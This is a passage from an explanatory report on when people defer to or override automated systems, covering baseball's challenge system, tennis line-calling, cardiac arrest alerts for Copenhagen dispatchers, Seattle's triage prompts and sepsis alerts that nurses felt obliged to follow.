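A player who challenges and loses also gives up a chance to correct a later call. Let *G* be what the team gains if the call is reversed and *V* the value of the challenge it loses if the call stands. The earlier threshold for overriding a machine applies here with *k* equal to *V*/*G*, so challenging helps the team on average when the probability that the umpire was wrong is above *V*/(*G* + *V*). Suppose a challenge is worth 0.1 runs on average. The player should then be more than 50% sure before challenging if a reversal would also be worth 0.1 runs, but only more than 10% sure if it would be worth 0.9 runs.

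Players seem to roughly follow this logic. Among teams that still had both challenges, Baseball Reference found that 60.2% of first-inning challenges succeeded but only 36.3% of those in the ninth, when little of the game was left to save them for. The rate was 55.1% with the bases empty and 41.3% with the bases loaded. A low success rate can therefore reflect sensible risk-taking rather than poor perception of pitches, which may explain part of the gap between batters and catchers.

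Players also fail to challenge wrong calls that hurt their team. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first-inning pitch to Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals with two runners on base. The umpire called it strike three, although the tracking data put it outside the zone. Marte's team had both challenges left, but he did not challenge, and the inning ended. In a June game, Arizona's catcher Gabriel Moreno did not challenge when the umpire called a ball on what should have been strike three. Junior Caminero hit the next pitch for a three-run home run. Moreno told the Arizona Daily Star (2026) that he had moved late while catching the ball and could not be sure where it had crossed the plate. His team had also asked players not to challenge in the first five innings unless they were certain.

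Arizona challenged cautiously, so in early July it had the third-highest success rate in the league and was tied for the fewest challenges. Its assistant general manager, Mike Fitzgerald, recognized that a team can challenge too rarely, and compared such a team to a basketball player who makes 85% of his three-point shots and so isn't taking enough of them. But he also thought, though he had no evidence, that a run of failed challenges would make players reluctant to try again.

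The opposite mistake is to use up the challenges too soon. Seattle's Randy Arozarena used both of his team's challenges in one plate appearance in the first inning. In the ninth, his teammate Cal Raleigh got a bad call and had no way to contest it.

The limit on challenges does little harm when a mistake is obvious and the moment is important, because players notice such mistakes and have good reason to save a challenge for them. At the 2026 World Baseball Classic, which did not use ABS, a called third strike on a pitch well below the zone eliminated the Dominican Republic. A challenge would almost certainly have reversed the call. Under the limit, most mistakes that go uncorrected are close calls or happen in minor situations.

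However, teams that are good at challenging calls benefit disproportionately. The Associated Press reported that, by Baseball Savant's measure of runs gained and lost through overturned calls, Cincinnati came out 16.8 runs ahead over the season and Cleveland 13.4 behind. Rewarding skill at appealing is reasonable in a game, but much less so in a dispute with an insurer over medical care.

### Why the league kept its umpires

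MLB could have automated every call, as South Korea's professional league has done since 2024. It had tried full automation in lower leagues from 2019, with the plate umpire hearing each decision through an earpiece and announcing it. From 2022, MLB also tested a system that let the umpire's calls be challenged, and it chose that system in 2024 after a survey of players, coaches and fans. Wang and colleagues report the results.

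| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpires, with challenges to ABS | 54% | 47% |
| Umpires only | 38% | 30% |
| ABS for every pitch | 8% | 23% |

One reason for keeping the umpire is to preserve framing, a skill in which the catcher moves subtly while catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Many in baseball regard framing as an art, though an outsider might call it cheating, and it would be useless if cameras called every pitch. Under the challenge system, a catcher can still fool the umpire, but a batter who isn't fooled can challenge the call.

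In a labour contract that began in 2020, the umpires' union agreed to cooperate in developing and testing the system and to assist if the league adopted it. In September 2025 a committee of six team owners, four players and one umpire approved the challenge version. It is less clear what umpires as a whole wanted, though league executives told Wang and colleagues that some would have preferred full automation.

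Umpires did influence how MLB defined the strike zone. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional box, with upper and lower limits that depend on the batter's stance. When MLB programmed ABS to enforce a box in 2019, the system called strikes on steeply dropping curveballs that clipped a small part of the box. Umpires had always called those pitches balls, and they warned the league that nobody would believe they were strikes. MLB therefore replaced the box with a flat rectangle, which it later moved from the front of the plate to the middle. In 2023 the league also tried to set the zone from each batter's stance, but gave up because the data were unreliable.

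MLB chose the exact percentages of height partly because it wanted more action. It tried top edges between 51% and 56%, hoping for fewer strikeouts and fewer walks, but a smaller zone cut strikeouts and added walks. The final zone is slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

ABS cameras may well locate the ball better than an umpire can, but the league decided whether a pitch at 54% of a batter's height should be a strike, which complicates the claim that ABS is more accurate. MLB publishes no official accuracy figures for ABS. Fans interviewed by Wang and colleagues still trusted it almost completely, with one putting it at 99% accurate, and they gave the animation as their reason.

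### How umpires changed their calls

The possibility of a reversal may affect the calls that nobody challenges. To find out, Lee and colleagues estimated where, at each edge of the strike zone in each season, an umpire was equally likely to call a ball or a strike, and how sharply the calls switched around that point. They then projected the trends from 2015 to 2025 forward a year and compared them with the 2026 calls.

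The boundary between umpires' ball and strike calls moved closer to the ABS zone than the trend predicted, but umpires do not seem to have become much better than expected at telling which side of it a pitch was on. The comparison cannot show that fear of reversal caused the shift, because every umpire came under the challenge system at the same time and the official zone changed with it.

After a reversal, umpires adjusted their calls near that edge of the strike zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into their next game. Calls also came to depend less on the player's status. Torey Lovullo, Arizona's manager, told the Arizona Daily Star that when he was a player, he complained to an umpire that a pitch called a strike had been well outside. The umpire agreed, but said it was a strike for Lovullo and would not have been for his famous teammate Ken Griffey Jr.

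Some pitchers think the change has favoured batters. Arizona's Zac Gallen and Merrill Kelly believe that umpires who are unsure now call a ball and leave the fielding side to challenge it. Walks rose from 8.4% of plate appearances in 2025 to 9% by early July, which fits their account, but a smaller strike zone would also increase walks. Their teammate Geraldo Perdomo, a batter, complained that pitches barely touching the edge of the zone, which umpires used to call balls, had become strikes.

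ESPN reporter Jeff Passan, quoted in Deseret News, said that umpires can also speak to the ABS operator through a microphone during games and learn, for example, that they have been calling strikes on pitches slightly off the plate. The system can therefore influence an umpire's judgement even when players do not challenge a call.

### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye review

Tennis offers a better test, because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to compare officials with and without review. Its main data set covers 474,097 bounces in 698 men's singles matches at 35 tournaments, including 109 matches played before review began. The researchers linked the records to lists of challenges and checked the links against video, so they could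 recover the official's original call even when a challenge had reversed it.

Hawk-Eye's reported average error is 3.6 mm, and the ball is about 67 mm in diameter. The researchers treated its readings as correct, which is reasonable for most bounces but less so for those within a few millimetres of the line. Human officials were far less precise, and before review they called "in" about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 mm out.

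Once their calls could be reviewed, officials became more inclined to call close balls in. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls landing up to 20 mm inside it. The estimated fall is too imprecise to rule out no change, but the difference between the two changes is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers used only tournaments with data from both before and after review was introduced, that difference was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

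A likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is over and the winner is clear. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued. The chair umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players can dispute that decision. An official who wants to avoid such a dispute will say nothing when in doubt.

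Within a match, officials also became less likely to call close balls in after a wrong "in" call was reversed, and more likely to do so after a wrong "out" call was reversed. The second reaction was stronger, by about nine percentage points per reversal. This could be because officials were embarrassed at being overruled in front of a crowd, learned from the correction, or disliked the argument that follows. Almog and colleagues cannot separate these explanations.

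The study found no overall sign that officials took less care once a machine could catch their mistakes. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between matches, though this could be chance. But the error rate rose by 7.3 points on serves landing within 20 mm of the line, which are among the hardest calls in tennis.

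| Per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes corrected by a challenge | none | 3.44 |
| Mistakes left standing | 13.89 | 9.02 |

In unadjusted counts, about 72% of the officials' mistakes near the line stood even with review. Players were allowed two or three failed challenges per set and very rarely used them all, so the limit was not the immediate cause. They may have missed the mistakes, or held back in case they needed a challenge later. Giving them more challenges might have corrected few extra calls. An appeal system that relies on the affected person to notice the error will miss many errors, however many appeals it allows.

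Whether the change in officials' behaviour was good depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both do equal harm and corrections do none, the benefit of review was about 32% larger than predicted from the officials' old habits. If a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the benefit was smaller than predicted.

Clay-court tournaments did not use Hawk-Eye to review calls in those years. A ball leaves a visible mark on clay, and the experienced official Lars Graf explained that Hawk-Eye's result might differ from the mark the umpire was pointing at.

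### Wimbledon without line judges

Wimbledon began allowing players to challenge line calls in 2007. In 2025 it replaced its roughly 300 line judges with automatic calls on every ball. Players no longer had to notice a mistake or decide whether to use a challenge on it, and they could no longer challenge a line call. The chair umpire remained and had to make the call if the system failed to. If the umpire could not tell where the ball had landed, the players would replay the point.

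On 6 July 2025, the Russian player Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Britain's Sonay Kartal were level at four games each in the first set, and Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the next game. Kartal hit a ball that television replays showed landing out, but no call came. The umpire stopped play, consulted the official in charge of reviews and ordered a replay of the point. Kartal won the game, and Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that they had stolen it from her. Pavlyuchenkova still won the match.

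The All England Club, which runs the tournament, said the system's operators had switched it off by mistake on part of the court for one game. It had missed three calls in that time. The umpire made two of them himself, although nobody had told him that the system was off. The Zurich controller in 2002 likewise did not know that technicians had switched off his visual alert. An automatic line-calling system is silent when a ball is in, so its silence during a failure can be mistaken for a decision that the ball was in.

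The umpire had formal authority to call the third ball out. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had also seen it land out, and she thought he had been afraid to make such a big decision. If there had been line judges, another person would have been responsible for that line, and she could have challenged a wrong call. The club apologised to both players and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the ball tracking by hand.

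## Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen and a system that detects cardiac arrest

Copenhagen's emergency medical service gave its software much less power than tennis and baseball give their cameras, whose ruling on a challenged call is final. From September 2018, a program analysed emergency calls as they happened and displayed an alert when it found signs of a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The dispatcher could ignore the alert. Software that gives health workers alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient is called clinical decision support. The program detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not clearly help them detect more.

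### The dispatcher's task and the model

A caller to 112, the Danish emergency number, first reaches the police, who pass medical calls to a dispatcher. About 70% of Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics, with six weeks of extra training. They cannot see the patient, so they must judge from the caller's answers whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If they suspect a cardiac arrest, they send an ambulance and a physician-staffed unit, and tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) until help arrives. Only about 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers miss about a quarter of those, partly because many patients gasp after collapsing, which can be mistaken for breathing.

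The Danish company Corti built the model. One part turns the audio into text and another classifies the text, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* During a live call, the model recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second and triggers an alert once that probability passes a set threshold. The alert includes no explanation, so a dispatcher cannot tell whether it came from a description of gasping or from a transcription error.

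### The comparison on recorded calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014 (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, 2019). In 918 of these calls, the national cardiac arrest registry confirmed a cardiac arrest that a dispatcher could have recognised.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cardiac arrests caught) | 84.1% | 72.5% |
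| Specificity (share of other calls correctly not flagged) | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value (share of alarms that were correct) | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The model caught 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, and the dispatchers caught only 10 that the model missed. The dispatchers therefore had very little information the model lacked that helped them find extra cases. But they were better at recognising when a patient was not in cardiac arrest. The percentages imply about 2,900 false alarms from the model and 1,300 from the dispatchers, though the dispatchers' figure is rough because the researchers had to search dispatch logs for words such as "lifeless".

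The model gave its yes-or-no results at the end of each recording, which would be too late to help a caller. Blomberg and colleagues suggested using its alerts to prompt dispatchers to focus on breathing and consciousness, and advised against letting it send ambulances by itself.

### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Because the servers were too small, the model processed only about 75% of the 226,130 calls. When it flagged a call, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

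The researchers randomised 5,242 flagged calls and then kept only those with a confirmed cardiac arrest. They also dropped calls that could not fairly test recognition, such as repeat calls about the same patient and calls where someone had already started CPR. This left 318 calls with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

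| | Alert visible (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points for the change in recognition. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a modest one.

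Over the whole period, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests. The rates in the trial are higher because it included only cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, which were also easier for dispatchers to recognise.

### How many alerts per cardiac arrest

The model wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls that were not cardiac arrests, but those make up nearly all calls. At the rates in the trial, 10,000 calls would include about 66 cardiac arrests. The model would correctly flag 85% of these, or 56, and wrongly flag 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, or 258. A dispatcher who saw every alert would see 314, or 5.6 for each cardiac arrest the model flagged.

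| Per 10,000 calls | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests caught, out of 66 | 56 | 51 |
| False alarms | 258 | 40 |
| Alarms per cardiac arrest caught | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The dispatchers judged about 99.5% of all calls correctly, compared with 97.3% for the model. The model outperforms them only if missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than raising a false alarm. It surely is, but the model raised 218 more false alarms than the dispatchers while detecting five more cardiac arrests.

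Most of the correct alerts were also for cardiac arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers missed a confirmed cardiac arrest in 32 of the 2,661 calls with hidden alerts. If the alerts had been visible, dispatchers would have seen about 83 for each cardiac arrest they would otherwise have missed.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Dispatchers had good reason to be cautious, because most alerts were false alarms. An alert raised the probability of a cardiac arrest from below 1% to about 18%, which justifies more questions but is not conclusive. Discounting such an alert is not necessarily algorithm aversion. The number of alerts is unlikely to have overwhelmed dispatchers, since those shown to them averaged only about five a day across the centre.

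The average alert came after 1.39 minutes, about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, so late alerts do not explain much. But dispatchers took another 20 seconds to recognise the arrest after a visible alert, and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. Dispatchers who saw the alert may have spent that time asking questions they would have asked without it.

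Blomberg and colleagues focused mainly on compliance. They concluded that dispatchers had not followed the alerts, and wrote that the research team should have trained them more. Dispatchers did miss 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. But dispatchers who took every alert seriously and checked it before acting could have produced about the same average times.

The trial was also too small, and it was designed to detect a larger gain than was possible. The researchers planned for 356 calls per group, enough to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier study. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the flagged cases without seeing an alert, so even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,750 cardiac arrests per group to have an 80%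 chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points.

The same dispatchers handled calls with visible alerts and calls with hidden ones, so they may have learned from the visible alerts and then done better when the alert was hidden. This would have made the alerts look less useful than they were.

The small room for improvement and the small sample are the best supported of these explanations, because both follow directly from the trial's numbers. Starting CPR instructions was also a weak point. Dispatchers who saw alerts recognised 296 cardiac arrests but started instructions in only 206 calls. Some callers were health workers or could not reach the patient, but the gap of 90 is about four times the number of arrests these dispatchers failed to recognise.

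### What a duty to obey might have changed

Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could choose whether to act on alerts, so the trial cannot show how they would perform if they were required to, as nurses are in some hospitals. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%.

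That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. In the calls where following the model would have changed the response, it was right only about 3% of the time. By the threshold given earlier for overrides, following it in those calls is worthwhile only if a needless response does less than 1/28 of the harm that recognising a cardiac arrest prevents. A city with spare ambulances might accept that trade, but a city where needless trips often delay help for other critically ill patients should not.

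The benefit per case is also less than one life saved, since only about 30% of the patients in the trial regained a pulse. The estimate leaves out the extra physician-staffed vehicles and the callers who would start chest compressions on someone whose heart was beating. It also assumes that dispatchers required to obey the system would still catch the cases it misses, though automation bias could make them less alert when no warning appeared.

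A milder rule could require dispatchers to ask again about breathing and consciousness after every alert, but leave the decision to them. A false alarm would then usually add a few seconds to the call instead of sending an ambulance unnecessarily.

### Later studies of AI in dispatch

The Copenhagen team later examined the model's mistakes during the trial period in *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023). According to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), missed cases often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Dispatchers also struggle with ambiguous descriptions, so they may be least able to correct the model in the cases it tends to miss.

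The same review describes a Swedish evaluation in which a model detected 86% of cardiac arrests in a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Another model was less accurate than dispatchers, at 75.0% compared with 76.8%. A third was more accurate overall than call-centre specialists but underestimated urgency more often.

Of the 18 studies in the review, published between January 2021 and August 2026, only two were randomised trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, which took place in two Swedish regions. It covered situations where at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In half of these situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient at highest risk and showed whether its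 confidence was high or low. The ambulance dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

With the software's advice, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient, as judged by vital signs on arrival, in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% without it. Ties counted as correct. The evidence for a real gain is weak. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Lee, Kim and Chang rated the trial at high risk of bias.

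Still, the advice may have been easier to use than Copenhagen's alerts. The dispatcher had to put one patient first anyway, so following the software did not require an extra ambulance, and there was time to talk it over.

Researchers have begun testing ChatCPR, an AI program they built to coach bystanders through CPR once a cardiac arrest has been recognized. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that it met every basic criterion in simulated emergencies. It also did better than 911 dispatchers, according to UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*. The simulations don't show how it would do with a panicking caller, and the researchers present it as a complement to dispatchers.

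Emergency centres are adopting AI faster than trials are testing it. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted AI to be used first for routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

### Seattle's prompts to send callers to a nurse

Since December 2023, Seattle's Fire Department has used Corti's software to analyse all 911 medical calls and prompt dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that dispatchers keep "ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

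Transfers to the nurse line nonetheless rose by 32%. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of Copenhagen's 2019 and 2021 studies, credited the prompts, though he had put the increase at 50%. If he is right, optional prompts can change what dispatchers do, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of the rise the software caused. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently, but they did not.

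A wrong prompt in Seattle could delay an ambulance that a patient needs, whereas a wrong alert in Copenhagen could send one unnecessarily. Callers sent to Seattle's nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance, because the city's usual response-time standards do not cover them. The department had no figures on whether the prompts improved outcomes for patients.

It also did not tell callers about the software, so a wrongly diverted patient has little chance of contesting its part in the decision. An official named Scoggins later told a city council member that tracking these calls was up to the ambulance contractor because they were "now out of our system", according to the trade site FireRescue1. In November 2026, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that the department had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race. Experts called on the city to suspend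 the software until a public evaluation was complete.

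## Nurses ordered to follow sepsis alerts

Copenhagen's dispatchers could ignore a cardiac arrest alert without asking anyone. Some American nurses say they cannot do the same with sepsis alerts, although the hospitals that use the software describe it as advice. In disputes at UC Davis Medical Center in California and St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, a nurse at each hospital thought the steps required after an alert were wrong for the patient, and one complied while the other refused.

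### From a risk score to an order

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's response damages its organs. It affects an estimated 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million of them, according to figures cited in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024). Treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis is hard to spot early because its first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other possible causes.

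The most widely used warning software comes from Epic, which supplies electronic health records. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and other entries in the record. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, and the score alone does not require anyone to act.

The hospital sets the score that triggers an alert. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. With a threshold of 9, it would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. Staff would have had to check about 42,000 patients to find 4,800 with sepsis. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

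The hospital also writes a protocol for responding to an alert, which typically includes blood cultures, a lactate test for signs of poor circulation, and antibiotics. Patients with septic shock or very low blood pressure should also get 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg person. The federal government measures how often hospitals complete a list of such steps, known as SEP-1, so managers have their own reason to want every step done.

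Finally, a supervisor tells a particular nurse to carry out the protocol. A nurse who objects at this point has to disagree with a superior.

### Melissa Beebe and the patient with leukaemia

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises what Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a sepsis alert for one of her patients. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, which can cause abnormal white cell counts without an infection. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any flagged patient. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she believed she could be disciplined if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative.

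UC Davis, however, said the protocol was recommended but not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagreed with an alert should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It said that doctors and nurses had the ultimate authority, and that nurses would face discipline for an override only if it was "blatantly against standards of care".

Both sides agree that the nurse should call a doctor, but Beebe understood the call as a request for permission. The hospital's exception would not have reassured her much either. A nurse who skips a sepsis protocol cannot be confident that managers will consider the decision reasonable if the patient then dies of sepsis, a risk Beebe avoided by drawing the blood.

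The negative result does not show that the hospital was wrong to want the test. Suppose one alert in five is correct. A nurse who overrode alerts at random would be right 80% of the time, but by the threshold given earlier, these overrides would do more harm than good if missing a case of sepsis is more than four times as bad as a needless blood test. If it is 50 times as bad, the nurse should be 98% sure that the patient does not have sepsis before overriding. Beebe may have been that sure, and she knew more about her patient than the score reflected. Still, a hospital can reasonably make the blood test the default.

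### Adam Hart and the patient on dialysis

Adam Hart refused an order that was riskier for the patient. He was assigned to help in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's system while he was listening to the ambulance crew. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told him to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

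When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the extra fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order, citing the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. This account comes from Hart, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman.

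Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the prediction, not to the prediction itself. The woman may well have had sepsis, and a perfect model could have led to the same order. Two litres of fluid can do far more harm than a blood test to a patient whose kidneys cannot remove the fluid, so a nurse needs less certainty to refuse the fluids than to refuse the test. A hospital could therefore require the blood test after every alert but let the nurse withhold the fluids until a doctor has seen the patient.

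Hart's objection succeeded because a doctor happened to be within earshot. Otherwise he would have had to keep refusing his supervisor's order or find a doctor while the patient waited.

### How advice acquires real authority

Both hospitals said their staff's judgement came first. But a nurse can follow an alert without explaining anything, while overriding it means calling a busy doctor or arguing with a supervisor, and taking the blame if the patient gets worse. This difference can give the software real authority even if the hospital's written policy gives it none.

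Audits can add to the pressure. Boussina, Allison, Quintero and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomised 66 emergency doctors at UC San Diego. Some received quick feedback from a language model on whether their treatment of each patient had met SEP-1. These doctors complied in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the others. The biggest difference was in the fluid requirement, which went unmet in 1.7% of cases with feedback and 13.2% without it.

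This was the kind of treatment Hart refused to give. Some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping, because compliance with the fluid requirement depends heavily on what doctors write down. The trial found no significant difference in deaths, but it had only 301 patients and could have missed a real difference.

A protocol can also take up a nurse's time without dictating treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said that its care teams made the decisions and that it tested the tools rigorously.

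### The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals would have a stronger case for restricting overrides if the software were much better than nurses at recognising sepsis, but Epic's first model was not good enough to support that case. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

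Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

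The first model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. An alert that mostly repeats a doctor's suspicion is a poor reason to overrule a nurse. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

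Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced a fairly simple statistical formula with a more flexible model that each hospital can train on its own patients, and it used a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

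| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians' first response | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but staff would still need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

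The last row of the table covers only cases that the model caught, so it does not prove that the model outperforms staff. It shows the time between the score crossing the threshold and clinicians first ordering antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it could not include cases they never treated. It also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model could not score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

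The results suggest that the model can draw attention to some patients hours earlier, but they do not show that it is better than a nurse at judging whether a particular patient has sepsis. Testing this would require nurses and the model to assess the same patients independently, much as the Copenhagen researchers compared their model with dispatchers on recorded calls. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models that use medical records cannot detect how patients walk or answer questions, which nurses and doctors can.

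### Do the alerts save lives?

An alert can help even if nurses are better judges, because nurses cannot watch every patient all the time. The best-known evidence comes from TREWS, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins that monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Researchers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

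Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it measures the effect of a prompt response. Responses were not randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when the signs were clear or the ward was quiet, either of which could affect survival. Clinicians were also free to disagree with the alerts. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, they evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those.

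Nurses had similar freedom with COMPOSER, a model used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. From December 2022 its alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to involve a doctor. They could reply that they would notify a doctor at once, that treatment was already under way or that they did not suspect an infection. They replied that they would notify a doctor in more than half of cases. Each nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month on average, partly because the model made no prediction when a patient's data differed too much from its training data.

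Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the alerts began with 1,152 afterwards. Mortality afterwards was 9.5%, and their statistical model predicted it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to about 22 fewer deaths in five months. But mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so the recorded fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points depend on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers did not check whether the alerts harmed patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

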